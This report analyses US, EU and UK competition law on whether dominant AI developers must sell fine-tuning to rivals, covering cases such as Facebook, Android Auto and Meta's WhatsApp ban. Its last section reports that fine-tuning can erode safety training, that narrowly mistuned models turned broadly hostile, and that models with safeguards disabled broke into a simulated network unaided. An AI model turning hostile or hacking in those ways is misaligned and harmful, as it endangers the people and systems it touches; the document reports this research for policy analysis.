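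The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (June 2021) dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Facebook because the agency had not adequately alleged monopoly power. The FTC had claimed that Facebook had more than 60% of "personal social networking" without explaining how it measured that share. The judge also discussed Facebook's access restrictions in case the FTC refiled. He didn't need this discussion to decide the motion, so it doesn't bind other courts, but it shows how a judge might approach restrictions on fine-tuning.

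He gave three reasons for letting monopolists refuse their rivals. Forced sharing can discourage both sides from investing, since the leader must share what it builds and the rival can wait for access. Judges would have to set prices and terms, which they do badly. And regular negotiations between competitors can lead to collusion. The first reason applies strongly to frontier models, which cost billions to develop. The second is weaker when a developer already sells fine-tuning at a published price, because a court could order it to offer the rival the same terms.

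From *Aspen* and later cases, the judge took a three-part test:

- The monopolist previously dealt with the rival voluntarily, and presumably at a profit.
- It still sells the same product to other customers in a similar position.
- It gave up short-term profit when it stopped, and the only conceivable reason was to exclude the rival.

Facebook's general policy of refusing to deal with its competitors was lawful under this test, even if Facebook adopted it to stop them from growing. The FTC argued that the policy deterred developers from adding features that might compete with Facebook, but the judge replied that Facebook had no duty to avoid deterring them.

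The judge called Facebook's refusal to deal with Vine "plainly lawful" because Facebook had never given Vine access before. He thought that cutting off apps that already had access might have been illegal, but he didn't decide the question because those events were too old. The FTC had sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows an injunction only against a firm that is breaking the law or about to, and the last cut-off in the complaint dated from 2013. The Justice Department has broader powers to seek injunctions. The FTC can pursue past violations in its own administrative proceedings, but it had not done so in this case.

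Timing could matter as much in AI. Windsurf lost most of its access to Claude for less than two months. A developer that restored a rival's access to fine-tuning before the FTC finished investigating might avoid an injunction under Section 13(b), though the rival could still sue for damages.

The FTC's other theory, "conditional dealing", relied on *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), in which a dominant Ohio newspaper refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station. This was illegal because the newspaper was using its hold over advertisers to cut the station off from its customers. Facebook's policy was narrower because it restricted what developers could do with Facebook's own interfaces, but they could still build versions of their apps for other social networks. The judge compared this to a newspaper that merely refuses to print advertisements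 mentioning the radio station. He also pointed out that any refusal to supply a competitor can be redescribed as an offer to supply it on condition that it stops competing, so applying *Lorain Journal* to every such condition would eliminate the general rule that firms may refuse to deal with rivals.

In January 2022, the judge let the FTC's second complaint proceed, but without the claims about access to interfaces. He called its facts on monopoly power "far more robust and detailed" than those in the first, according to Next TV's *Court Allows FTC's Facebook Antitrust Suit To Proceed*. In 2023, an appeals court upheld his dismissal of a parallel suit by the states, including their challenge to the access policies. After a trial over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, the district judge ruled for the company in November 2025 because the FTC had not proved that Facebook still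 had a monopoly.

A start-up that loses access to fine-tuning would have one advantage over the apps that Facebook cut off, because fine-tuning is a paid service and the lost fees would appear in the developer's accounts. Facebook's interfaces were free, so it is hard to show what profit Facebook gave up by closing them.

### United States v. Apple

A more recent ruling shows how a plaintiff might avoid the three-part test. In March 2024, the Justice Department and a group of states accused Apple of illegally maintaining a smartphone monopoly. They alleged that Apple held back five kinds of product that would make switching phones easier: cloud-streaming apps, messaging apps, smartwatches, digital wallets and "super apps", which contain many smaller programs. Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it concerned lawful refusals to deal. The law firm Mintz (2025) quotes Apple's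 argument that the government can't force it to open its platform to third parties "on terms and conditions that those parties prefer".

In *Opinion*, Neals (2025) rejected that argument and let the case proceed. The judge reasoned that the government was accusing Apple of restricting app developers and phone users in ways that protected its monopoly, not of refusing to deal with rival phone makers. Those restrictions fall under a more general test. The plaintiff first shows harm to competition, the defendant then offers a genuine business justification, and the plaintiff can rebut it or show that the harm outweighs the benefit. This is much easier for a plaintiff than proving that exclusion was the only conceivable motive. Neals also planned to consider Apple's conduct as a whole, whereas the judge in the Facebook case had said that a series of lawful refusals doesn't become unlawful when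 added together.

Some coding tools, such as Windsurf, resemble the super apps in this case because a programmer who gets used to one can change models without changing tools. If a dominant developer restricted such tools to make it harder for its users to switch models, a plaintiff could argue that the developer was protecting its position in models, and Neals's reasoning would help that argument. It would help a plaintiff much less if the developer only wanted to sell more of its own coding tool, because the toolmaker would then be a rival complaining that it had been refused supply.

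The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge must accept the plaintiff's factual claims as true, and it may never be reviewed on appeal. In July 2026, Apple and the Justice Department were in early settlement talks with no trial date set, according to Claims Journal's *Apple in Early Settlement Talks With DOJ Over Antitrust Case* (2026). By then Apple had changed several of the practices in the complaint. In October, Epic Games worried that a settlement would do nothing to deter Apple, AppleInsider's *Vocal developers dismayed at DOJ considering antitrust settlement with Apple* (2026) reports. The two sides were still exchanging evidence that month. Mendes (2026), in *Apple and DOJ at impasse over document cutoff in antitrust lawsuit*, describes a dispute over the cutoff date for the documents Apple must hand over.

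### Favouring your own product

US law has no separate offence of self-preferencing. A developer that gives its own coding agent a fine-tuned model and offers competitors only the standard version breaks Section 2 only if its conduct meets the ordinary requirements. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court also said that using a monopoly in one market to gain an advantage in another is illegal only if there is a dangerous probability that the firm will monopolize the second market too. A developer with most of the market for models could therefore favour its own legal research tool fairly safely, as long as many other legal tools remained. Ramzanali and Rajan go a little further, writing that nothing in current law stops OpenAI from favouring Harvey, in which OpenAI's fund has invested. This is roughly right for a simple preference, although an exclusive contract could still be illegal.

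Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition", which can include conduct that the Sherman Act doesn't reach, but only the FTC can enforce it. Courts have limited its scope. In 1984, an appeals court overturned an FTC order against makers of a petrol additive, holding that the agency had to show either an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent legitimate reason for their conduct. A vetting rule with a false safety rationale might therefore violate Section 5 even if the developer wasn't a monopolist, though a rule with a genuine rationale probably wouldn't.

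Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that the FTC could also use this power to write a general rule against discrimination by model developers, though they expect such a rule to be challenged in court. It might not survive. In 2024, a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's ban on most non-compete agreements before it took effect, ruling that the agency had no power to issue it. The FTC dropped its appeal the next year.

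The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have gone further, but it never reached a vote of the full Senate after a committee approved it in January 2022. It would have barred the largest online platforms from unfairly favouring their own products and from withholding from rivals features that their own products could use. A plaintiff wouldn't have needed to prove an earlier course of dealing or a sacrifice of profit. The bill could have covered a developer that lets its own coding agent use a tuned model but refuses competitors.

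Ramzanali and Rajan think the bill would probably have covered AI models. But the FTC and the Justice Department would first have had to jointly designate each platform, based partly on its size. Google would have been an obvious candidate. OpenAI and Anthropic are less certain, because the bill's drafters had app stores, search engines and online marketplaces in mind.

### Four ways to deny fine-tuning

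The table assumes that the developer has monopoly power. In practice, any of these claims could fail on that point before a court considered the developer's conduct.

| What the developer does | What decides the claim | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Never offers fine-tuning | Whether it dealt with the rival before | Very weak |
| Offers it, then withdraws it from everyone | Whether it still sells to similar customers | Very weak |
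| Withdraws it only from rivals | Whether it gave up profit for no other reason | Weak to moderate |
| Offers it only to customers that don't compete | Whether the condition keeps customers from dealing with its rivals | Weak for a ban on competing products; fairly strong for a ban on using rival models |

A developer that trains its own models but has **never sold fine-tuning** is in much the same position as Verizon, whose internal systems were not for sale. Judging by their public offers, this applies to the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A start-up could reply that it used to fine-tune an older model from the same company. A court would then have to decide whether the new model is the same product, and the developer could point to its different price, abilities and risks. If the court treated the new model as a different product, the developer could choose its customers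 again with each release.

A vetted service is a harder case. Suppose a developer offers fine-tuning of a new model to approved banks and hospitals but rejects a coding start-up from the beginning. Like Otter Tail, it sells the product to others, but it has never sold it to the start-up, and the refusal to Vine was lawful for that reason. The Supreme Court hasn't overruled *Otter Tail*, so the start-up would have an argument, but recent lower-court decisions mostly favour the developer. This example is the closest to the concern about vetted-only customization, and current law gives a rejected newcomer less protection than an established customer.

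OpenAI's wind-down is an example of a service being withdrawn from everyone. Its existing customers had a course of dealing with it, which satisfies the first part of the test. But once the service closes, they can't point to similar customers that still receive it. OpenAI also has an ordinary business reason, since it says demand has fallen. Even an internal message celebrating the harm to Cursor might not change the result, since Microsoft won despite what Gates wrote about Office. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if OpenAI quietly kept the service open for selected large customers, because the withdrawal would then no longer be general.

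A rival has its best claim based on a refusal alone when the developer **withdraws access only from rivals**. The rival had access, other customers still have it, and the developer has given up fees. The claim then depends on the third part of the test. In the invented example, denying fine-tuning left the developer $50 worse off if half of the departing users switched to its tool, which would be a sacrifice, but $40 better off if 80% did. The rival would need the developer's internal forecasts to know which applied.

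A plaintiff would also have to rule out other explanations for the refusal, and developers usually have one. A claim that exclusion was the only conceivable motive could be defeated by the reasons Anthropic gave for cutting off Windsurf, by those OpenAI gave for trying to leave Cursor, or by a credible safety concern. The claim would be strongest if the developer cut off only its competitors, kept serving other customers who posed the same risks, refused an offer of full payment and had capacity to spare. No public case meets all of these conditions.

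If a developer offers fine-tuning on the condition that customers don't build competing products, the condition is probably lawful when the developer is simply refusing to fine-tune models for its competitors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia treated Facebook's similar policy as an ordinary refusal to deal. A ban on using a tuned model's outputs to train a rival model is probably lawful too, because it limits what customers do with the developer's own service and leaves them free to buy from others.

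The result changes if the developer offers fine-tuning only to customers that agree not to use other companies' models. The newspaper in *Lorain Journal* imposed the same kind of condition. A court would ask how much of the market the condition closed to rival developers, and wouldn't require proof of earlier dealing or lost profit. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), an appeals court noted that an exclusive contract usually has to cover about 40 to 50% of a market to break Section 1, but a monopolist's contracts can break Section 2 with less. Fine-tuning customers alone may make up too little of the market to reach even the lower level, unless they include the makers of the large coding tools, who buy so much of the models' output.

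A vetting process could impose an unwritten exclusivity condition, for example if reviewers approved only applicants that used no other supplier. Clear published rules make this easier to detect, and they also protect the developer. In a 2023 note, *FTC Sets Sights on Generative AI*, the law firm Perkins Coie advised AI platforms that well-defined access policies reduce the risk of a duty-to-deal claim when a partner loses access. Microsoft publishes no criteria for its GPT-5 invitations, so a rejected applicant can't tell whether it was turned down for failing a security check or for buying too much from another supplier.

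## When do EU and UK law require a dominant firm to give access?

EU and UK law require dominant firms to deal with rivals more often than US law does. A dominant firm can usually refuse to share something it built only for its own use. But if it built the product for outside customers, EU law can stop it from refusing a rival, even one that could compete without access. This second rule would probably apply to a dominant developer that sells fine-tuning.

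### Article 102 and the Chapter II prohibition

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant firm from abusing its position. As in the US, dominance itself is legal. The European Commission and national authorities enforce the article, and the Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its annual worldwide revenue. In an exclusion case, the Commission generally has to prove that the firm departed from "competition on the merits", which means winning customers with better products or lower prices, and that the conduct was capable of keeping rivals out. The firm can then offer an objective justification, meaning a legitimate reason for its conduct, such as safety.

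The Chapter II prohibition in the UK's Competition Act 1998, which the CMA enforces, uses almost the same words as the EU rule. Since the UK left the EU, its courts and the CMA have had to stay consistent with EU case law from before 2021 unless they have good reason to depart from it. They can consider later EU judgments but don't have to follow them, including the two from 2024 and 2025 that would most help a customer refused access.

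Since September 3, 2026, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) have brought the EU case law on exclusion together in one document. The Commission withdrew its 2009 enforcement guidance after adopting them, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. The law firm Freshfields doesn't consider the guidelines a neutral summary, because they concentrate on the parts of the case law that make enforcement easier. They also don't bind the courts, so a court could disagree with some of what follows.

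Menlo's estimate of Anthropic's share rose from 40% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. The latter figure is above the 50% that normally indicates dominance, but the European Commission looks for a share that large over a sustained period. It also thinks a firm with less than 40% can be dominant if customers generally depend on it or if its competitors face serious capacity limits. That could matter in AI, where computing power is scarce, because a start-up can't easily leave its supplier if the other developers have no capacity to sell.

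### Bronner: inputs that a firm built for itself

Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, a small Austrian newspaper. A much larger publisher, Mediaprint, ran the country's only nationwide scheme for delivering papers to homes early in the morning, and Bronner wanted to pay to use it. In *Bronner* (1998), the Court of Justice set such strict conditions for requiring access that he had little chance of meeting them, because he could sell his paper by post and in shops, and nothing prevented other publishers from setting up their own delivery scheme.

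As the Commission now states the test, a dominant firm must share an input that it developed solely for its own use only if:

- the input is indispensable, meaning that the rival can't realistically duplicate it, can't get an equivalent elsewhere and can't compete viably without it;
- the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from that rival; and
- the firm has no objective justification.

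A substitute counts even if it is less advantageous for the rival. To succeed, Bronner had to show that a second delivery scheme wouldn't be viable even for papers with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's, not just that a paper as small as his couldn't afford one.

A start-up that can't fine-tune a closed model would almost certainly fail this test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each built a frontier model, so a large competitor evidently can, although the start-up may be too small to do so. Open-weight models are also substitutes, even if somewhat worse.

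### Magill, IMS Health and Microsoft

The courts added a condition for intellectual property because copyrights and patents are rights to exclude others. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters in Ireland and the UK each published a weekly guide to their own programmes and used copyright to stop a small publisher from combining the listings in one magazine. The Court of Justice upheld an order to license the listings. The broadcasters' refusal had prevented a new product that viewers wanted and the broadcasters didn't offer.

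*IMS Health* (2004) concerned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting sales of medicines. Drug companies had built their own systems around it, and a rival data company wanted to use it. The Court of Justice held that, to get access, the rival had to intend to offer something new rather than essentially copy what IMS already sold.

The EU's General Court loosened this condition in *Microsoft* (2007). Microsoft had refused to give makers of competing server software the information they needed to make their products work properly with Windows. The court didn't require these rivals to identify a specific new product, because it was enough that the refusal limited technical development. It also held that the survival of rivals in a few small niches didn't amount to effective competition.

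A coding tool that lets programmers switch between several companies' models might pass the new-product test, since an AI developer's own tool usually runs only its own models. A close copy of Claude Code would not pass. But it isn't clear that a request for fine-tuning access is an intellectual property case, because the customer never receives the weights and so is asking for a service more than a licence.

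### Android Auto

In 2018, the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations for electric cars. Enel ran more than 60% of Italy's public charging stations. That September, it asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's built-in screen, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Google refused. At the time, it supplied templates that let outside developers adapt certain kinds of app, but it had none for charging apps.

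Google first said that media and messaging apps were the only apps from other companies that Android Auto could run without a specific template. It later cited security and the need to ration engineering time for new templates. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million in April 2021.

The authority tried to fit the case into *Bronner*. According to Castillo de la Torre (2025), in *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, it considered Android Auto indispensable because drivers had no convenient and safe alternative at the wheel. Castillo de la Torre directs the competition team in the Commission's legal service but was giving his personal views. The authority's argument was strained because JuicePass worked on an ordinary phone. Google lost its first appeal, and Italy's highest administrative court then asked the Court of Justice whether Android Auto had to be indispensable to the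 app.

On February 25, 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Alphabet and Others*, usually called *Android Auto*, that the *Bronner* condition doesn't apply if a dominant firm developed its platform for outside companies to use as well as for itself. Refusing access can then be an abuse even if the platform only makes the outside company's app more attractive to consumers, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A refusal by an undertaking in a dominant position* (2025).

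*Bronner* is strict because forced sharing interferes with a firm's property and its freedom to choose whom it deals with, and may discourage it from investing. These reasons are weaker when the firm already serves some outside companies. Admitting another doesn't fundamentally change its business, as the law firm Skadden explains in *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025).

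Google could still win by showing that its refusal could not have harmed competition. But the Italian authority didn't have to prove that Enel had lost business, because a refusal can hinder competition even if the app and its competitors kept growing without access. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025) concludes that the analysis of effects can be cursory, since possible harm is enough.

A dominant firm can justify its refusal if no suitable template exists and creating one would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. The effort of building a template doesn't justify a refusal by itself. Unless one of those reasons applies, the firm must build the template within a reasonable time, and it can charge a fee that reflects the real cost and leaves it an appropriate benefit. The European Commission adds that a lack of engineers can justify taking longer,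 and that ignoring a request can be evidence that the firm had no good reason to refuse.

### Is a fine-tuning service an open platform?

A service that a developer sells to outside customers fits the judgment's reasoning well. OpenAI built its fine-tuning service for customers, and Microsoft offers GPT-5 fine-tuning to invited customers. A developer that accepts only a few customers has still built the service for others. JuicePass had never had access to Android Auto, so a newcomer that a developer rejected from the start could also bring a claim. US law is weakest in such cases.

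Android Auto lets an app run alongside Google's system without altering it, whereas fine-tuning changes how a model behaves. Each training job also uses scarce computing capacity. Because the developer still built the service for customers, a court would probably treat these differences as reasons for a fee, a queue or a safety check.

The law is much less clear for a developer that sells ordinary access to a model but has never sold fine-tuning for it, as is the case with the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The outcome depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the model, the developer opened it to outsiders when it launched the API, and fine-tuning resembles the missing template. The European Commission partly supports this view, because it accepts that a firm may need to do technical work before an input exists in usable form. But if the input is the ability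 to train the model, the developer has kept that for itself and *Bronner* applies.

No EU court has decided this point, but the developer probably has the stronger argument. Enel asked for the same kind of access that messaging apps already had, while a start-up asking to train a model wants access that no customer has.

| What a dominant developer has sold | Likely EU test | Claim of a refused rival |
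|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it uses the model only in its own products | *Bronner* | Very weak |
| Ordinary access, but never fine-tuning | Disputed | Weak to moderate |
| Fine-tuning, but only to approved customers | *Android Auto* | Moderate to strong |
| Fine-tuning, including to the rival until the developer cut it off | Rules on existing customers | Strong |

The way a developer runs its approval process can also break EU law. The Commission's examples of possible abuse include failing to set fair and transparent terms for access, answering requests late and delaying the start of negotiations. Microsoft publishes no criteria for its invitations to fine-tune GPT-5, and could be criticised on these grounds if it were dominant in the supply of models, but Menlo's figures show little sign that it is.

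A rejected start-up might also rely on *European Superleague Company* (2023), although the analogy is weak. Football's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, organized their own competitions and also decided whether anyone else could start one. The Court of Justice held that a dominant body with such a conflict of interest must have admission rules that are transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. A developer that vets its own competitors has a similar conflict, but it controls only its own models, whereas FIFA and UEFA could keep a rival out of professional football altogether.

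### Google Shopping and self-preferencing

A developer might supply everyone but treat its own product better. The leading EU case on this is *Google Shopping*. Google showed its own price-comparison service in a prominent box at the top of its search results, while its algorithms demoted competing services. Even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, on the fourth page. The Court of Justice upheld the Commission's €2.4 billion fine for this on September 10, 2024, according to Mondaq.

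Google argued that the Commission was in effect demanding access to the box and so should have had to show that the *Bronner* conditions were met. The Court disagreed because the rival services already appeared in Google's results, and the abuse was that Google treated them differently.

The judgment doesn't prohibit self-preferencing in general. Dominant firms can favour their own products unless, in the particular circumstances, they depart from competition on the merits and could exclude rivals. From the Google case, the European Commission draws three circumstances that can count against a firm:

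- Its rivals get a lot of their business through its platform and can't effectively replace it.
- The difference in treatment has no good reason, for example because it goes against the firm's usual interest in that market or against an expectation that the platform is open and neutral.
- The treatment influences users whatever the quality of the favoured product.

A dominant developer might give its own coding agent a specially tuned model and offer competitors only the standard one. The competitors may depend heavily on the developer, so the first circumstance could apply. The second is doubtful, because customers expect a search engine to show the most relevant results but don't generally expect a model developer to share all of its internal work. The third hardly applies, because programmers would choose the coding agent for its better model, whereas people clicked on Google's box because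 of its position.

*Google Shopping* is therefore weak support for a right to fine-tune. It would offer stronger support if a developer had promised equal treatment or slowed competitors' requests while running its own tool at full speed.

UK courts may be harder to persuade. In *Streetmap v Google* (2016), the High Court rejected a claim that Google had abused its position by showing its own map at the top of its search results. The judge found no appreciable effect on competition between online maps. He also thought Google had a good reason, since the map improved its search results.

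### Meta, WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

The live AI case nearest to this dispute is about WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an API, and AI companies used it to let people message their assistants. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, named ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller Luzia and Poke among them. (Teresa Ribera is the EU commissioner in charge of competition.)

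On October 15, 2025, Meta introduced a ban on general-purpose assistants using WhatsApp's API. The ban took full effect on January 15, 2026, and left Meta AI as the only assistant on WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority added the new terms to an existing investigation of Meta and moved towards a temporary order, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections in February 2026.

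Meta let the assistants back in for a fee on March 4. The Commission considered the fee equal to a ban, and on June 9 it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October 15. The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or until June 2029 at the latest.

The Commission's theory is that Meta refused access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties", according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). This theory applies the *Android Auto* rule to a firm that closed its platform after opening it. To make a temporary order, the Commission needed only to find an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had used this power only once before under the current rules,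 against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes Meta calling the order "regulatory overreach". Meta complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for. This is a fair point about price, but it doesn't explain why Meta began with a complete ban. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission's full decision, published in October 2026, rejected Meta's arguments that assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fees had restored real access.

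Meta appealed to the General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, its law firm in the appeal. The main investigation has no deadline. The Commission would struggle to win if the court applied *Bronner*, because ChatGPT has its own app and website, so WhatsApp is hardly indispensable to it. Steptoe, another law firm, thinks the final decision may depend on whether *Bronner* applies, as it writes in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*. It also notes that in 2001 a court suspended the Commission's temporary order in the *IMS Health* dispute.

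If the Commission wins, developers will find it harder to close a service to competitors after opening it. But a dispute over fine-tuning would differ from this case, because firms use WhatsApp to reach users rather than to improve a product, and Meta's position in messaging is far more settled than any developer's position in AI models. A complaint can also take too long to help. The Commission's order came almost five months after the ban took full effect, while Windsurf lost direct access to Claude for less than two months.

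EU law also differs from US law on fees like Meta's. In the earlier example, a rival toolmaker that paid $12 per user for the model lost money by matching the developer's own $15 price. Under EU law, this is a margin squeeze if the developer's tool would also lose money paying $12 for the model. A dominant firm can break the law by imposing a margin squeeze that could exclude equally efficient rivals. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a margin squeeze can be illegal even if the input isn't indispensable. A very high price for fine-tuning could therefore be illegal in the EU even though a US court would probably allow it.

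### The Digital Markets Act and the UK regime

The EU and the UK also regulate the largest digital companies without requiring proof of an abuse. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes a fixed list of duties on companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". Under the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" and then write rules for it.

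| | EU Digital Markets Act | UK strategic market status |
|---|---|---|
| Size | EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion in each of three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion | Revenue above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK |
| Position | A listed type of service with at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | Substantial and entrenched market power, and strategic significance, in a digital activity |
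| Duties | The same list for every gatekeeper, though some duties cover only certain services | Requirements that the CMA designs for each company |
| Main exceptions | Public health and public security; measures needed to protect a system's integrity | Benefits to users that outweigh the harm to competition |

OpenAI and Anthropic are valuable enough to pass the size test in the EU's Digital Markets Act, but the Act's list of services doesn't include foundation models. It does include virtual assistants, cloud computing, search engines and operating systems. In *A rare show of force* (2026), the law firm Houthoff took the view that even AI assistants did not yet fall squarely within the Act in June 2026. The Commission also designates services one by one. That June, the General Court annulled Meta's designation for Marketplace but upheld the one for Messenger, according to the Court of Justice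 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026). Google's status as a gatekeeper for search therefore doesn't extend to the Gemini API.

The Act might apply to fine-tuning sold through cloud services, but it wouldn't require a designated cloud company to offer fine-tuning to its rivals. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, through which both companies sell fine-tuning. It can designate a service even if the service falls short of the user thresholds. However, the Act's duty to give fair access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, its interoperability duty covers operating systems and virtual assistants, and its ban on self-preferencing applies to rankings.

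However, the Act would bar a cloud gatekeeper from using its business customers' non-public data to compete with them. This would protect the training examples and graders that a start-up uploads for fine-tuning.

The Act has no general exception for conduct that benefits consumers, but it has specific ones. For example, a gatekeeper can take necessary and proportionate steps to protect the integrity of an operating system. The Commission can also lift a duty for reasons of public health or public security, or suspend a duty that would threaten the viability of the gatekeeper's business in the EU.

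The UK regime is more flexible because it applies to any digital activity. If the CMA designated a frontier developer for supplying models, it could require the developer to offer fair terms and forbid it from favouring its own coding agent. Strategic significance would be easy to show, since so many businesses build on these models. "Entrenched" market power would be harder to show, because the CMA has to look at least five years ahead in a market where OpenAI lost almost half its share in two years.

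The CMA's first designations, in October 2025, covered Google's general search and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms. The search designation included the AI-written answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant. The CMA didn't designate any firm for supplying foundation models.

A designated company in the UK can defend conduct that breaks a requirement by proving that the conduct benefits users. The benefits must outweigh the harm to competition and be impossible to achieve without the conduct. The conduct must also be proportionate and leave effective competition in place. A developer could use this defence for a safety check on fine-tuning customers, but it would have trouble defending a rule that excluded only its competitors.

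### If only rivals lose fine-tuning

Suppose a dominant developer stops selling fine-tuning to makers of coding tools but keeps selling it to banks and hospitals. The toolmakers can still send ordinary requests to the model.

The closest precedent is *Commercial Solvents* (1974). A chemical company that supplied the raw material for a tuberculosis drug decided to make the drug itself and stopped supplying an Italian competitor. The Court of Justice found an abuse. The European Commission still lists cutting off existing customers who compete downstream as an example of conduct that may be abusive, provided those customers followed normal commercial practice and placed ordinary orders. The toolmakers therefore wouldn't have to prove that fine-tuning is indispensable.

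Firms that lose access to fine-tuning would have to show that the loss could weaken competition, which is more likely the more important fine-tuning is to their products. After dominance, this could be the hardest part of the case. If a good prompt works nearly as well as fine-tuning, few users will leave those products. A US court would also look at whether the developer sacrificed profit by refusing access, but the European Commission could bring a case even if it hadn't.

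The developer would then have to justify what it did with evidence. It might argue that toolmakers were using the service to copy its model, or that their tuned models were dangerous. The Commission accepts security and protection against unfair practices as legitimate aims, unless they are a pretext or the firm could achieve them by less restrictive means. In *Hilti* (1991), the General Court refused to let a dominant maker of nail guns decide for itself that competitors' nails were unsafe. The developer's explanation would be hard to believe if it kept selling fine-tuning to hospitals that posed the same risks.

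If the Commission won, the simplest remedy would be to restore the old terms, as it ordered Meta to do. Ribera defended that order partly because Meta didn't have to build anything new. Reopening fine-tuning would be just as simple while the developer was still running the service for others, but much harder after it had retired the model. The firms' nationality wouldn't matter. Half of the complainants in the WhatsApp case are American, so a Californian start-up that sells in Europe could complain in Brussels about a Californian developer.

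The toolmakers would have a good case in the UK too, because *Commercial Solvents* is old enough that UK courts normally follow it. They could also cite *Purple Parking v Heathrow* (2011), in which the High Court found that Heathrow Airport had discriminated unlawfully by moving competing valet-parking companies away from the terminal forecourts while keeping its own valet service there. The court rejected the airport's justifications, which included congestion. A toolmaker that had never been a fine-tuning customer would have a weaker claim, because it would have to rely on *Android Auto*, which UK courts are free to ignore.

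## When does safety justify excluding a customer?

A developer has a good safety reason to refuse a fine-tuning customer if the customer poses a real danger, the refusal would reduce it, and milder measures would not. For the newest models, a developer can easily demonstrate the danger, but it is harder to show that the firms its vetting rule excludes are the source. Courts have accepted some safety arguments and rejected others, depending largely on whose product was allegedly dangerous and who was responsible for addressing the danger.

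### How fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that this safety training shaped, so a customer can damage its results while teaching the model something else. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews studies in which this happened, including several that used harmless training data. Fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to", according to the title of a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues cited in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), which investigates the same problem. One common explanation is that safety training changes a model only superficially, so later training easily undoes it.

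The side effects can also spread well beyond the task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained models to behave badly at one narrow task and then asked them about unrelated subjects. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions after this tuning, and to none before it. The result shows that a developer can't judge a tuned model's safety by checking only the task it was tuned for. However, the researchers chose bad training data on purpose, so the study doesn't show what an honest customer's data would do.

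Fine-tuning doesn't remove every safeguard. A developer that runs the tuned model on its own servers can still monitor requests, block some answers and suspend accounts. The Decoder points out that these protections don't reliably carry over to open-weight models.

The refusals trained into a model also matter, and they have been improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gain came from new training techniques, so further training by a customer could reduce it.

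### What the newest models can do without safeguards

The best evidence of the risk is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government. It describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

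Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months building the network.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior that AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. But nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

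AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged" and are a poor guide to what ordinary users can do. They are more relevant to fine-tuning, because a customer's training might remove some of the same protection. But they still overstate the danger of a fine-tuned model that the developer hosts and monitors.

For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular tested the model on hacking real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The newest models are therefore much better at hacking than those of a few months earlier, but they still fail against some targets.

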